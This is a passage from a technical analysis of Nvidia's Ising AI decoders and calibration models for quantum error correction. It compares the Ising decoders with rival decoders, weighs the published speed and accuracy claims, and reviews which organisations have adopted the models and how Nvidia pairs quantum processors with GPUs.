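Like the surface-code models, Ising Decoder ColorCode 1 Fast is a pre-decoder, and it is paired with Chromobius as the global decoder. According to Nvidia's launch post, it has 17 layers, a receptive field of 13 and about 2.9 million parameters. Six layers with windows three cells wide are enough for that receptive field, so the other 11 presumably only combine channels within a cell.

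The network uses "bottleneck" blocks, which reduce the number of channels, run the compute-intensive three-dimensional convolution on the smaller set, and then expand the result. In Nvidia's simulations, it produced fewer logical errors than a plain convolutional network with 7.1 million parameters and the same receptive field.

A convolution needs a rectangular grid, so the software stretches the triangle onto one. A distance-13 patch then takes up 13 × 19 cells, but only 127 of the 247 hold a data qubit. The geometry channels mark a six-qubit check with 1 and a four-qubit check with 2/3.

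The training labels needed a new correction. The hardware measures both checks of a tile together, then applies an operation that depends on one of the results. This operation can move three flips from one half of a hexagon to the other. The two patterns are equivalent, but a simulator that compared successive rounds would record changes on six qubits even when no new error had occurred. According to *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for color codes*, the software avoids this by calculating the operation from the current round's faults alone.

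The software also needs new rules for choosing between equivalent errors. Flips on three corners of a hexagon are equivalent to flips on the other three, which gives ten pairs of equivalent errors, and the rules must choose one error from each pair. Some sets of choices move errors around the patch endlessly, so the researchers picked a set that lets the errors stop moving.

Despite the name "Fast", this network is the slowest of the four with published timings, at 8.74 microseconds per round for distance 13, compared with 3.44 for the quickest. It is also the most accurate of them. Nvidia's researchers describe all four as deliberately tiny and expect larger ones to do better.

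### The 347-fold reduction in errors

Nvidia advertises 347.7 times fewer logical errors than Chromobius alone and 7.3 times its speed, both at distance 31 and p = 0.003. The gains are much smaller at the distances that early machines might use.

| Distance | Qubits, colour code | Qubits, surface code | Reduction in logical errors | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 49 | 1.79x | Slower |
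| 9 | 121 | 161 | 2.88x | Slower |
| 13 | 253 | 337 | 5.56x | 2.5x |
| 21 | 661 | 881 | 31.21x | 5.3x |
| 31 | 1,441 | 1,921 | 347.74x | 7.3x |

These results are all for p = 0.003. At p = 0.001, which is closer to the best current hardware, the pipeline is barely faster at distance 13, taking 9.8 microseconds per round compared with 10.0 for Chromobius alone. The speed-up grows to 3.0x at distance 21 and 4.7x at distance 31.

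The 347-fold figure comes from simulation at the stated setting, whereas Nvidia extrapolated the threefold figure for the surface code. The only extrapolated results in the colour-code paper are the logical error rates for distance 31 at p = 0.001.

The reduction is so large partly because Chromobius does badly at this setting. According to the paper, a distance-13 patch with a pre-decoder makes fewer logical errors than a distance-31 patch with Chromobius alone. The best pre-decoder improves on Chromobius by only 5.56x at distance 13, so increasing the distance from 13 to 31 must reduce Chromobius's error rate by less than 5.56x. By the formula fitted to PyMatching, a surface code's error rate falls about 5,000-fold over the same range. Chromobius is therefore close to its threshold at p = 0.003, so adding qubits helps little. The pre-decoder raises the threshold, so its advantage grows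 with distance.

In this example, the improvement would save a colour-code machine more than 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. For storing data, however, Nvidia's researchers found that surface codes still reach a given logical error rate with fewer physical qubits, even without a pre-decoder. The colour code has about a quarter fewer qubits at equal distance, but it needs a larger distance to be equally reliable.

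Decoding also remains slow. At distance 13 and p = 0.003, the colour-code pipeline takes 14.9 microseconds per round, more than four times as long as plain PyMatching on the surface code. At distance 31 it takes 78.7 microseconds. By the parallel-decoding formula given earlier, a processor with one-microsecond rounds would then need about 118 of these pipelines for each logical qubit to avoid a backlog. If it used Chromobius alone, it would need about 870 copies.

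The case for colour codes therefore depends on whether their simpler logical gates save more resources than the extra qubits and decoding work use. Nvidia says they probably do under some conditions, but it has simulated only storage. Its researchers leave full support for operations between patches to future work.

Nvidia's launch post also calls Chromobius state of the art, but its paper acknowledges that another decoder, VibeLSD, makes fewer logical errors. Chromobius is therefore a weak baseline for accuracy, though a fair one for speed. VibeLSD lets colour codes reach a target error rate with about as many qubits as surface codes, but nobody has yet shown that it is fast enough for real-time use at large distances.

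### Bivariate bicycle codes

A surface or colour code usually stores one logical qubit per patch, while a bivariate bicycle code stores several in one block. The best-known example, the gross code, stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits at distance 12. Including check qubits, it uses 288 physical qubits, while 12 surface-code patches of the same distance would need 3,444. However, some checks involve qubits that are far apart, which makes the code difficult to build on a flat chip. A single error can also set off more than two checks, so ordinary matching does not work.

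Howe, Maurya and colleagues (2026) explain in *TCBP-JOBS* that the qubit savings also depend on the decoder. With Tesseract, a slow and very accurate decoder, the gross code is about as reliable as surface codes of distance 13 to 15 and uses 14 to 19 times fewer qubits. With faster, less accurate decoders, the saving drops to about ten times.

The Picasso Lab at UC San Diego, which tested Ising on the surface code, also tried a neural pre-decoder on bivariate bicycle codes. Convolutions suit the surface code's grid but not a code with long-range checks, so the lab used a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network that does not assume a grid. According to Quantum Computing Report, the pre-decoder reduced logical errors by a factor of 14 at p = 0.01, but the benefit disappeared at higher error rates. The lab concluded that a network's structure should match the connections in the code, and it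 plans to try graph neural networks, which pass information along those connections.

This evidence is thin. The trade report cites a technical blog post by the lab, and there does not appear to be a paper. The report doesn't specify the noise model or the global decoder. It also describes p = 0.01 as very low, though this is ten times the error rate of today's best processors. The number may be a misprint, or the lab may have used a simplified noise model, in which codes tolerate much higher error rates. The lab used its own network, so the experiment tested the general idea of a neural pre-decoder rather than a model Nvidia had released.

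Other researchers have had some success with neural networks that decode these codes without a second stage. *Machine Learning Decoding of Circuit-Level Noise for Bivariate Bicycle Codes* presents a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and tests it on a code with 72 data qubits. The Quantum Insider's *AI Decoder Could Cut Quantum Errors by Up to 17×, Study Finds* (2026) covers a convolutional decoder from Harvard, whose block design Nvidia borrowed for its colour-code network. Howe and colleagues, however, describe the results of neural decoders on the gross code as mixed, and note that each network needs training for its particular code and noise.

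Pre-decoding doesn't have to use a neural network, either. *Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) surveys pre-decoders for these codes, including a circuit design that could serve an estimated 1,800 logical qubits on one chip. The April version of Nvidia's error-correction library uses separate real-time pipelines, one with the Ising pre-decoder for the surface code and another with a conventional algorithm, Relay-BP, for the wider family that includes bivariate bicycle codes.

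### Rival decoders

Ising's competitors include neural networks from Google, decoders built into specialised chips, and variants of belief propagation. Most of the competitors' figures in the table come from a compilation by Howe and colleagues. The Ising figures are for p = 0.003.

| Decoder | Code and distance | Published speed | Hardware test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaQubit | Surface, 3 and 5 | Not given | Recordings from Google's Sycamore |
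| AlphaQubit 2 | Surface, up to 11; colour, up to 9 | Under 1 µs per round | None cited |
| Google's real-time software decoder | Surface, 5 | 63 µs average latency | Live on a Google processor |
| GARI on a programmable chip | Gross code, 12 | 0.596 µs per round | None cited |
| Relay-BP on a programmable chip | Gross code, 12 | 0.024 µs per iteration | None cited |
| BP-OSD on a GPU | Bring's code, 3 | 67 µs median latency | Live on Quantinuum's Helios |
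| Ising Fast with PyMatching | Surface, 13 | 2.1 µs per round | Recordings from Willow, at distances 3 to 7 |
| Ising ColorCode 1 Fast with Chromobius | Colour, 13 | 14.9 µs per round | None |

Google's AlphaQubit is a transformer-based network. Manor and colleagues note that Google trained it on simulated errors, then fine-tuned it on recordings from the processor used to test it. In that test, AlphaQubit made fewer logical errors than matching. Ising was tested on Willow without such fine-tuning, so the two hardware results do not show which design is better.

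AlphaQubit 2, from late 2025, competes more directly with Ising. It has near-optimal accuracy and meets the one-microsecond target on surface codes up to distance 11. Nvidia's researchers object that it predicts only whether the logical qubit has changed. Ising also outputs corrections to individual qubits and measurements, which makes it easier to divide a large problem into blocks and join the results. This matters for operations that merge many patches, but much less for a single small patch, where AlphaQubit 2 looks stronger on the published figures.

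Specialised chips are faster still. The programmable chips in the table are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure for one task. The 0.024-microsecond figure for Relay-BP covers only one iteration. The algorithm repeats until it finds a correction that explains the syndrome, so a case that needed 100 iterations would take 2.4 microseconds.

Nvidia's Groq 3 chips, designed for fast AI inference, now compete with its own GPUs for decoding. They follow a schedule fixed before the program starts, so decoding times are predictable. According to Nvidia, they decode surface codes more than ten times as fast as PyMatching on a CPU, a bigger speed-up than any it reports for Ising on the surface code, though the settings may differ. The decoders Nvidia describes for these chips are conventional algorithms, one of them supplemented by a tiny neural network,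 rather than Ising models.

Nvidia also reports that the chips run each iteration 14 times as fast as FPGAs. It is probably not comparing them with the FPGA design in the table, because each iteration would then take a fourteenth of 0.024 microseconds, which is less than three cycles of the Groq chip's clock.

Belief propagation is the usual starting point for codes that matching cannot handle. On quantum codes it often fails to converge on one explanation of the errors, because several are equally good. Howe and colleagues found that after ten iterations it had not converged in 92.5% of runs on a distance-11 surface code at p = 0.002, or in any run on the gross code at p = 0.003. BP-OSD then ranks the possible errors and solves for a correction among those near the top. Relay-BP instead gives parts of the calculation a memory of earlier values, which helps it converge, according to NVIDIA's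 *Real-Time Decoding, Algorithmic GPU Decoders, and AI Inference Enhancements*.

Conventional algorithms also have better evidence from live hardware than Ising does. In December 2026 Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion computers, said its 98-qubit Helios had completed a universal fault-tolerant logical computation while a GPU decoded errors. "Universal" here means that the computation included operations beyond Clifford gates. Ur Rehman (2026), in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*, reports that the system used Nvidia hardware. EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026) adds that the final decoding for the most complex test took place offline.

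The two live latencies in the table, 63 and 67 microseconds, have different implications because the two machines take different amounts of time per round. Google's superconducting processor completes dozens of rounds in that time, while a round on a trapped-ion machine can take milliseconds, so the same delay is a small fraction of one round. The table's entries can't be ranked by speed because they mix latency, time per round and time per iteration, as well as different codes, noise levels and chips.

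The Willow recordings allow a fairer comparison, because Manor and colleagues ran several decoders on the same data and the same type of CPU. At distance 7, Tesseract made fewer than half as many logical errors as PyMatching, but took about 305 milliseconds per run instead of 0.017. BP-OSD was about as accurate as PyMatching but more than 10,000 times slower. It therefore makes little sense for a small surface code, though it may be useful for codes where matching fails.

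### The "13,000x" algorithm

Nvidia announced another decoder, TCBP-JOBS, on 16 November 2026, together with a partnership with IBM and Fermilab. Nvidia says TCBP-JOBS makes decoding for error-correction research up to 13,000 times faster.

TCBP-JOBS starts with ten iterations of belief propagation. BP-OSD normally uses only the final estimate for each possible error, but a real error may look likely in early iterations and less likely later. In trajectory-calibrated belief propagation (TCBP), a neural network with just 529 weights converts each error's whole history of estimates into a probability. In a test on the gross code at p = 0.003, ranking errors by this probability, with no other change, reduced failures from 30.8% of runs to 8.2%.

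The second stage, JOBS, ranks the errors by these probabilities and finds a correction from the top of the list. It also tries 15 slightly shuffled versions of the list, because errors with nearly equal probabilities may be in the wrong order. It searches for more likely corrections from each starting point and returns the best one. A GPU can run all 16 searches at once.

The baseline for the 13,000x figure is Tesseract, which searches for the single most likely set of errors. Howe and colleagues obtained the figure on bivariate bicycle codes, using one of Tesseract's most thorough and slowest settings. The speed-up depends heavily on the comparison:

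| Tesseract setup | Speed-up with TCBP-JOBS on one GPU |
|---|---|
| Thorough search, full error model, one run at a time | Up to 13,000x |
| Simplified error model, one run at a time | 10x to 7,400x |
| Simplified error model, large batches on a 72-core CPU | 2.6x to 1,400x |

The last row is the most relevant for researchers, who usually simulate millions of runs and can keep every core busy. The speedup can be large even in that case. TCBP-JOBS decoded a benchmark of 24.2 million runs in 45 minutes on one GPU, while Tesseract needed 130,257 hours of processor time, or about 12 weeks on a 64-core server. At that speed, researchers could compare many more codes before anyone builds a machine that uses one.

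TCBP-JOBS roughly matched or beat Tesseract's accuracy in most storage tests between p = 0.001 and p = 0.004. At p = 0.0005 and below, Tesseract was more accurate on the gross code, because TCBP-JOBS missed some combinations of four errors. Useful machines may well operate in that range. The paper's abstract mentions this weakness, but the version of the abstract on Nvidia's research page for *TCBP+JOBS* omits it.

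The new decoder is also far too slow for a superconducting processor. It needed at least 55 microseconds per round in the storage tests, and 4.08 milliseconds for 12 rounds of the gross code at p = 0.002. It could be fast enough for ions or neutral atoms, whose rounds are slower.

TCBP-JOBS is not part of the Ising family. Nvidia announced it as a CUDA-Q algorithm and distributes it in the CUDA-Q error-correction library. Howe and colleagues discuss the Ising pre-decoders as related work. As of early December 2026, ColorCode 1 Fast appears to be the newest Ising decoder.

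## Who adopted the models, and what they have reported

At the April launch, Nvidia listed twelve organisations as already using Ising Calibration and twelve as deploying Ising Decoding. Infleqtion and IQM are on both lists, so there are 22 organisations in all. Quantum Computing Report went further in its launch coverage, writing that four of the organisations had already deployed the decoder.

A name on a supplier's list could mean anything from a download to daily use. The table therefore separates four levels of evidence:

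- **Named**: Nvidia lists the organisation as a user.
- **Own statement**: the organisation says it has used Ising.
- **Described integration**: the organisation explains what Ising does, or will do, within its own system.
- **Published result**: the organisation reports measurements of how well Ising performed.

A dash means that the organisation is not on that list. Those marked "named" may be doing more than Nvidia's list reveals.

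| Organisation | Type | Qubit technology | Ising Calibration | Ising Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia Sinica | National academy, Taiwan | Superconducting | Named | – |
| Atom Computing | Company | Neutral atoms | Named | – |
| Conductor Quantum | Company | None (control software) | Described integration | – |
| Cornell University | University | No group specified | – | Named |
| EdenCode | Company | None (decoding research) | – | Published result, simulation |
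| EeroQ | Company | Electrons on helium | Described integration | – |
| Fermilab | US national laboratory | Superconducting | Described integration | – |
| Harvard (engineering school) | University | Neutral atoms | Named | – |
| Infleqtion | Company | Neutral atoms | Named | Published result, simulation |
| IonQ | Company | Trapped ions | Named | – |
| IQM | Company | Superconducting | Described integration | Named |
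| Lawrence Berkeley's Advanced Quantum Testbed | US national laboratory | Superconducting | Named | – |
| National Physical Laboratory (NPL) | UK measurement institute | Superconducting in this work | Own statement | – |
| Q-CTRL | Company | None (control software) | Described integration | – |
| Quantum Elements | Company | None (simulation software) | – | Named |
| Sandia | US national laboratory | Trapped ions, among others | – | Named |
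| SEEQC | Company | Superconducting | – | Named |
| UC San Diego | University | None (decoding research) | – | Published result, apparently simulation |
| UC Santa Barbara | University | No group specified | – | Named |
| University of Chicago | University | No group specified | – | Named |
| University of Southern California | University | No group specified | – | Named |
| Yonsei University | University | No group specified | – | Named |

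### Users who helped write the benchmark

*QCalEval* has 32 authors, 20 of whom come from eight of the twelve calibration users: Conductor Quantum, EeroQ, Fermilab, Harvard, Infleqtion, IQM, Lawrence Berkeley and NPL.

IQM sells superconducting computers, Berkeley's testbed runs experiments for visiting researchers, and NPL specialises in measurement. Their staff tune processors for a living and know how experiments go wrong, so the faults in the benchmark are probably ones that laboratories encounter. Their involvement also helps explain how Nvidia could describe the model as already in use on the day it was released.

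But these organisations contributed data and expertise to the project, so their adoption is weaker evidence that Ising is better than the alternatives. Nvidia also modelled its simulators on partners' measurements, so Ising may read their plots better than those of a laboratory that had no part in the project. It would be stronger evidence if an outside laboratory tried Ising and Gemini on its own plots and chose Ising.

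### IQM: inspecting many qubits at once

IQM, a Finnish company, announced its calibration system on launch day. The company added AI agents to its existing calibration software. At each stage, the agents inspect the results for all the qubits at once.

Reading plots in parallel could save a lot of inspection time. If a model takes ten seconds to read a plot, 100 plots take about 17 minutes one after another, but only ten seconds in parallel with enough GPUs. The measurements take as long as before, and a stage that depends on an earlier one still has to wait for it.

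IQM argues that calibrating qubits one at a time cannot keep up because the number of interactions between them grows faster than the number of qubits. This is true of unwanted interactions (crosstalk), which can in principle affect any pair, and a 100-qubit chip has 4,950 pairs. The number of intended connections grows much more slowly, and a ten-by-ten grid has only 180. Parallel inspection helps with both kinds, but it doesn't reduce the number of measurements needed to find crosstalk between distant qubits.

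IQM says its approach removes the need for quantum specialists on site. That claim goes further than Nvidia's documentation, which recommends that experts check the model's conclusions. IQM doesn't name a machine or give a calibration time, error rate or comparison with its earlier software. Its announcement covers only calibration, although Nvidia also lists IQM as a decoder user. IQM has separately described work on connecting its processors to Nvidia GPUs for error correction.

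### Fermilab, NPL and Berkeley

Northwestern, whose researchers measure qubits at Fermilab's underground site, gives the clearest account of a working installation. It reports that Fermilab runs Ising on a central GPU cluster. Researchers reach Ising through the same address as Fermilab's other AI models, so they don't need GPUs of their own.

The researchers use Ising to find charge jumps in their scans, which is closer to physics research than to routine tuning. The model counts the jumps, gives their positions, separates clean scans from disturbed ones and flags patterns that may come from an unknown source of noise. It also assesses whether the qubit's surroundings stayed stable during the scan.

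Grace Bratrud, who leads the experiment and is an author of *QCalEval*, said the tool could eventually identify jumps in real time. Researchers could then watch for charge jumps in one qubit while monitoring another for a different kind of disturbance. Northwestern says the team validated these abilities on its data, but does not give the share of jumps that Ising found or the number of false alarms. The test also used a type of scan that the model had already been trained on, in synthetic form.

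NPL used Ising to check whether a qubit's T₁ is stable. A qubit in state 1 tends to decay to 0, and T₁ is the time after which the chance of still finding it in 1 has fallen to about 37%. T₁ varies, so experts normally have to keep checking it. According to NPL, Ising can classify T₁ as stable, drifting or changing suddenly. An operator can plan around a slow drift but may have to stop using a qubit whose T₁ suddenly collapses.

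NPL announced this on 16 April as a demonstration, without naming a processor or giving an accuracy figure. The same stability check is one of the experiments in QCalEval, so Ising had trained on this kind of plot too. NPL's wider aim is to develop independent benchmarks for quantum computing, and building one with a supplier somewhat conflicts with that aim. The next phase of its project may be more useful to other laboratories because it includes methods for determining when they can trust an AI model's measurements.

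The evidence for Berkeley Lab is less direct. The lab connected QubiC, its open-source control system, to one of Nvidia's DGX Spark computers, and published a video of AI agents calibrating qubits with this equipment. The agents may use Ising, but the note accompanying the video does not mention it. Nvidia's list is the only direct evidence that the testbed uses Ising.

### Q-CTRL: a product that could use Ising

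In its launch-day post, Q-CTRL announced an Ising integration and reported an impressive hardware result, which it credits to its own software. Readers could easily attribute that result to Ising by mistake.

Guilmart and Shih (2026), in *Beyond the "Big Model"*, say Ising can interpret measurements for Boulder Opal Scale Up, Q-CTRL's calibration product. Decisions would still follow that product's own rules. A planned installation at Elevate Quantum, a US quantum technology consortium, would be a good place to test what Ising adds. Q-CTRL had not yet measured the benefits of the integration.

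The hardware result came from a 21-qubit superconducting processor made by QuantWare. Boulder Opal tuned it from scratch in a few hours without human help, and recovered a part of the chip that human operators had given up on. The median fidelity of single-qubit operations reached 0.9988, or about 0.12% error. Q-CTRL calls this a twofold improvement on the operators' result, which presumably means that the error rate halved, since fidelity cannot exceed 1.

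This is stronger evidence for automated calibration than anything the launch partners reported about Ising. But Guilmart and Shih argue against giving a large general model control of a processor. They would rather build known physics into the software and use AI for narrower tasks, such as spotting anomalies in a particular customer's data.

### Decoding tests by Infleqtion and EdenCode

Infleqtion tested the decoder on a type of error that Nvidia's simulations leave out. Infleqtion's *Bringing AI-Accelerated Quantum Error Correction to Neutral-Atom Logical Qubits* explains that an atom can leak into states other than 0 and 1, or escape. The detector reads some leaked states as 0 and others as 1, so the decoder may receive odd check results with no sign that an atom has leaked.

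Infleqtion combined Ising with Leaky, a simulator of leakage errors, and tested a distance-9 surface code. It used the released network without retraining and added leakage to a fixed level of ordinary noise, with 262,144 runs for each of two measurement bases. Infleqtion concluded that logical performance "remains strong", but it gives no logical error rates or decoding times in its text and describes the simulations as heuristic.

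The number of runs limits what such a test can establish. At p = 0.003, 262,144 runs would produce about 240 logical errors, according to the formula fitted to PyMatching, which leaves out leakage. That is enough to detect a moderate difference between decoders, but at p = 0.001 there would be only about one error. Infleqtion reports a two-qubit fidelity of 99.73% after discarding some runs, or an error rate of about 0.27%, so the test is large enough for hardware about as accurate as Infleqtion's is now.

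Infleqtion's machines may not yet need the faster decoding that the company presents as a major benefit. The company cites work by its chief scientist for quantum information on a path to reading out atoms in 60 microseconds. Each round of error correction would then take at least that long. In Nvidia's tests at distance 13 and p = 0.003, PyMatching alone needed between 3.4 and 5.2 microseconds per round, so it would already keep up. Ising's speed would matter more for much larger codes or where a program has to wait for a decoded result.

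Better use of leakage information may help more. If the hardware detects that an atom has leaked or disappeared, the location of the error is known, and the error is called an erasure. A distance-9 code can correct any eight erasures, but only four errors in unknown places. Infleqtion proposes training Ising on this information. The released network has no input channel for it, so the company would need to change the network's design as well as its weights. Infleqtion has not reported running Ising on Sqale, its neutral-atom computer.

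EdenCode, which had early access, used Nvidia's training framework to build its own networks. According to Quantum Computing Report, EdenCode trained six networks, with between 50,000 and 7.1 million parameters, on repetition codes. These codes are similar to the three-bit code described at the start and protect against only one type of error. Combining the networks with PyMatching reduced logical errors by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 compared with PyMatching alone. The PyMatching stage also ran seven times as fast, though this excludes the network's running time.

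The tests included simple noise and correlated noise, in which one faulty gate causes several related errors. Most of the improvement probably came from the correlated noise, because matching is already close to optimal for a repetition code with independent errors. The trade report does not give separate results for the two types of noise.

EdenCode's most useful finding is that its smallest network helped at distance 3 but made results worse at distance 9, while its largest helped at every distance tested. Nvidia's networks can run on a patch of any size without retraining, but EdenCode's finding suggests that they may need to be larger to remain useful on larger patches. In Nvidia's own results at p = 0.003, Fast similarly reduces errors at distance 5 but increases them at distance 21.

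UC San Diego's Picasso Lab also reported the surface code gains described earlier (Quantum Computing Report, *Evaluating Neural Pre-Decoding with NVIDIA Ising*). Nvidia lists SEEQC and Sandia without specifying a machine or a use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia's new quantum layer cut Fermilab's design work*, reports that Sandia uses another Nvidia product, CUDA-Q Logical. This confirms that Sandia works with Nvidia, but not that it uses Ising.

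### Later adopters and wider use

Aegiq, the British photonics company, announced in June 2026 that it was using Ising. It was not on either launch list and is not among the organisations behind QCalEval, so its report of saving engineering time comes closest to an outside customer's assessment. However, Aegiq belongs to Nvidia Inception, Nvidia's programme for start-ups, according to Ur Rehman.

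Staff give the Aegiq agent instructions such as "Check the performance of the single photon source." They can also ask it to look for better settings near the current ones. Aegiq says this brought Artemis to its target performance. The company also says it is using Ising Decoding for its planned error-corrected machines, but gives no details.

Diraq, an Australian company that makes qubits from electron spins in silicon, has also adopted Ising Calibration. It uses the model to read charge stability maps, which plot a sensor's signal against the voltages on two electrodes. Lines on the map mark the voltages at which an electron enters or leaves a quantum dot. Physicists use these lines to find settings that hold the right number of electrons, but labelling them by hand can take hours.

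Diraq says in an undated account that manual calibration would take a year of an expert physicist's time, and that it can now train calibration models in days. These figures are not directly comparable, because training a model is only part of calibrating a processor. Diraq attributes the improvement to machine learning on an Nvidia system that it first installed in May 2025. It describes Ising as a recent addition and gives no separate result for it. The model's benchmark scores are not much help in judging how it performs on Diraq's quantum-dot processors, because QCalEval has no quantum-dot experiments.

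Some companies both use and distribute the models. Conductor Quantum began offering access to the first calibration model and both surface-code decoders through its own programming interface on 15 April, as described in *NVIDIA Ising Calibration agent and QEC Decoding models*. This makes Ising easier to try but does not show how many people have done so.

Researchers outside the launch group have mostly tested Ising or compared it with their own work. The groups behind RiverONE and *RIZZ*, for instance, used its benchmark. Manor and colleagues ran both surface-code decoders on Google's data in September, without funding or direction from any company. They call their study the first assessment by anyone other than Nvidia's authors. Infleqtion and EdenCode had already reported simulated tests in April, but Manor and colleagues appear to have been the first to use hardware data.

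*Vibe Calibration*, the paper from the Beijing team that calibrated 108 qubits, describes Nvidia's release as "a concurrent effort" and explains that Ising reads single plots, while the Beijing model chooses and runs the next measurement.

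## How Ising fits Nvidia's plan to join quantum processors to GPUs

Unlike most organisations that use Ising, Nvidia doesn't build or run quantum processors. Its interest is in the conventional computers that work alongside them. At the April launch, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a large claim for those computers, saying that "AI will become the control plane of quantum machines", according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia launches open models for AI-based quantum computing* (2026).

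The term "control plane" comes from computer networking. A router's data plane forwards packets, while its control plane determines which routes they take. In a quantum computer, the qubits and the pulses acting on them correspond to the data plane. The control plane is whatever determines which pulses to send, which settings to use and how to respond to errors.

### Which control tasks Ising performs

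The times in this table are typical of superconducting processors.

| Control task | Time available | What performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping and timing pulses | Nanoseconds | Control electronics |
| Following fast drift in a setting | Microseconds | Control electronics |
| Correcting local errors | About 1 µs per round | Ising pre-decoder |
| Making the final decoding decision | About 10 µs | PyMatching or another global decoder |
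| Choosing the program's next step | Microseconds | CPU and control electronics |
| Judging a calibration plot | Seconds | Ising Calibration |
| Choosing the next experiment and changing settings | Seconds to minutes | An AI agent and the laboratory's software |

Ising performs two of these seven tasks, and another program makes the final decision in both cases. Huang's claim fits AI in general better than it fits Ising alone, since the agent that chooses experiments is also built around a language model. But conventional electronics still perform the fastest tasks.

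*Platform Architecture for Tight Coupling of High-Performance Computing with Quantum Processors* (Caldwell, Khazraee and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulation of a single-qubit gate whose best settings drift over time. Updating the settings every microsecond instead of every ten microseconds cut the gate's error from roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. A model that takes seconds to read a plot cannot update the settings that often, and neither can a GPU if the signal takes four microseconds to reach it and return.

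### From the qubits up to the models

The control electronics are closest to the QPU. They generate the pulses, digitise the returning signals and keep the channels synchronised, typically with a four-nanosecond clock. Most are built from FPGAs, reconfigurable chips that some groups also use as decoders. Caldwell and colleagues count dozens of designs in the industry, most of them proprietary.

NVQLink connects these electronics to a nearby computer with GPUs over ordinary Ethernet. Caldwell's group, which includes Nvidia staff and researchers from several US national laboratories, proposed it as an architecture that other companies can build. Nvidia supplies a free circuit design that a maker of control electronics can add to its own FPGAs without revealing the rest of its firmware.

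The published latency from an FPGA to a GPU and back averages 3.84 microseconds, with a maximum of 3.96. The researchers measured it with 32-byte packets that the GPU returned unchanged, so these figures include no decoding time. They also exclude a short warm-up period, when packets took longer. The standard deviation was only 35 nanoseconds, and this low variation matters because a control system must be designed for the slowest packet.

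To keep the timing steady, the link does not resend lost packets. A resent packet would arrive late and could delay the ones behind it. If the cables corrupt fewer than one bit in 10¹⁵, a link that sends one small packet every microsecond should lose fewer than one packet every 11 days.

Caldwell and colleagues estimate that error correction needs about one terabit per second, though they give no measured bandwidth and set no minimum. A distance-21 patch has 440 checks, so at one bit per check, 100 logical qubits with one-microsecond rounds would produce 44 gigabits per second. Some decoders also use the strength of each readout signal, which could take 16 bits per check and raise the total to about 700 gigabits per second. The estimate therefore seems reasonable for a machine of this size, but a machine with one small patch needs far less.

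Besides decoding, the GPUs can speed up the data fitting in gate set tomography, a thorough way of measuring how a QPU's operations go wrong. For only two qubits, the method can take thousands of circuits and hours of fitting on a desktop computer. Faster fitting would let laboratories use it during calibration instead of relying on quicker tests that reveal less. The fitting is ordinary numerical work and does not involve Ising.

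CUDA-Q, Nvidia's open-source software platform, lets a programmer write the quantum and classical parts as one program. The quantum part calls a function named `device_call` to send data to a GPU or CPU and get an answer in real time. Superconducting qubits lose their state quickly, so their control electronics need the whole program in advance and send data straight to the GPU. Ions and neutral atoms hold their state longer, which leaves time for an ordinary CPU to pass messages between the control electronics and the GPU.

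The Ising decoders run on this system and are among several that a CUDA-Q program can call. Ising Calibration barely needs the fast link, because it receives a finished picture and takes seconds to produce a result.

### One round of syndrome data

Suppose Ising Decoder SurfaceCode 1 Fast and PyMatching are protecting a distance-13 patch on a superconducting processor.

1. The control electronics measure the 168 check qubits and convert the signals to 168 bits, or 21 bytes.
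2. The FPGA puts these bits in an Ethernet packet. The network card at the other end writes them directly into GPU memory, bypassing the CPU.
3. A program already running on the GPU detects their arrival. The software compares the bits with those from the previous round and adds the resulting detection events to the current block.
4. When the block is full, the Ising network corrects the local errors.
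5. PyMatching, running on a CPU, matches the remaining events. The software combines the two logical results.
6. If the program is waiting at a T gate, the answer travels back over the link, and the control electronics apply the follow-up operation or skip it. Otherwise the software just records the correction.

The link would take about four microseconds of Nvidia's ten-microsecond target response time, leaving six for decoding. In Nvidia's tests, the Fast network alone needed about 31 microseconds for a 13-round block, so decoding is the bottleneck. A slow response also makes the program less likely to finish correctly, because the logical qubit goes through more rounds while it waits, and each round carries a small chance of a logical error.

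No group appears to have published a live run of this whole chain with Ising. The best evidence that the rest of the chain works is Quantinuum's December experiment, which used a conventional decoder. Quantinuum's Helios computer sent data over NVQLink to an Nvidia GPU and used the answers at seven decision points, which gave 128 possible paths through the program. Ur Rehman reports that in a separate test, GPU decoding reduced the logical error rate from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations. But Helios uses trapped ions, so this does not test whether the link and a GPU can keep up with one-microsecond rounds.

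### Why Nvidia gives the models away

Because Nvidia makes no quantum processors, it can sell to all the companies that do, whichever type of qubit succeeds. Free models give these companies a reason to design their machines around GPUs. Constellation Research describes this as a way to build momentum among developers, and its analyst Holger Mueller said that "naturally, these advances run on the Nvidia platform".

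Decoding could sell a lot more hardware than calibration, since a compressed Ising Calibration 1.5 runs on one small desktop computer. Caldwell and colleagues cite an estimate that a 100-qubit machine running a program a million steps deep would need 200 trillion operations per second for Fusion Blossom, a conventional matching decoder. For an AI decoder with 25 million parameters, they estimate 50 trillion operations per second per logical qubit. With a tenfold allowance for other work, their estimate for 100 logical qubits is 50,000 trillion, or 250 times the figure for Fusion Blossom.

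Ising Fast has far fewer parameters, but it reuses them at every data qubit. At distance 21, that takes about 2 × 912,772 × 441 ≈ 800 million operations per round, or 800 trillion per second for one logical qubit with one-microsecond rounds. GPUs are very efficient at this kind of arithmetic, so the difference in cost is smaller than the ratio suggests. Still, if AI decoding becomes standard, every logical qubit will need substantial computing power from GPUs, Nvidia's main product.

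A diagram in Nvidia's 2 December post shows how it expects to divide the work in a future machine. The GPU calibrates the QPU and learns its noise, a Groq chip interprets the readout signals and decodes the syndrome, and a CPU directs the program. So eight months after releasing Ising, Nvidia was planning to move decoding off GPUs, the hardware Ising was designed for, and onto another chip that customers would also buy from Nvidia.

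### What "open" covers

Nvidia calls the family open source, but "open weights" is a better description of the calibration models. Anyone can download their parameters and fine-tune them with Nvidia's recipes, but the Ising landing page lists no training data for these models. Nvidia says the examples for version 1.5 came from an internal generator, so outsiders can't check which faults the simulators left out.

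The surface-code decoders are more open in practice. Nvidia has published the weights and the training framework, so a laboratory with enough GPUs could train an equivalent network from scratch. QCalEval is public too.

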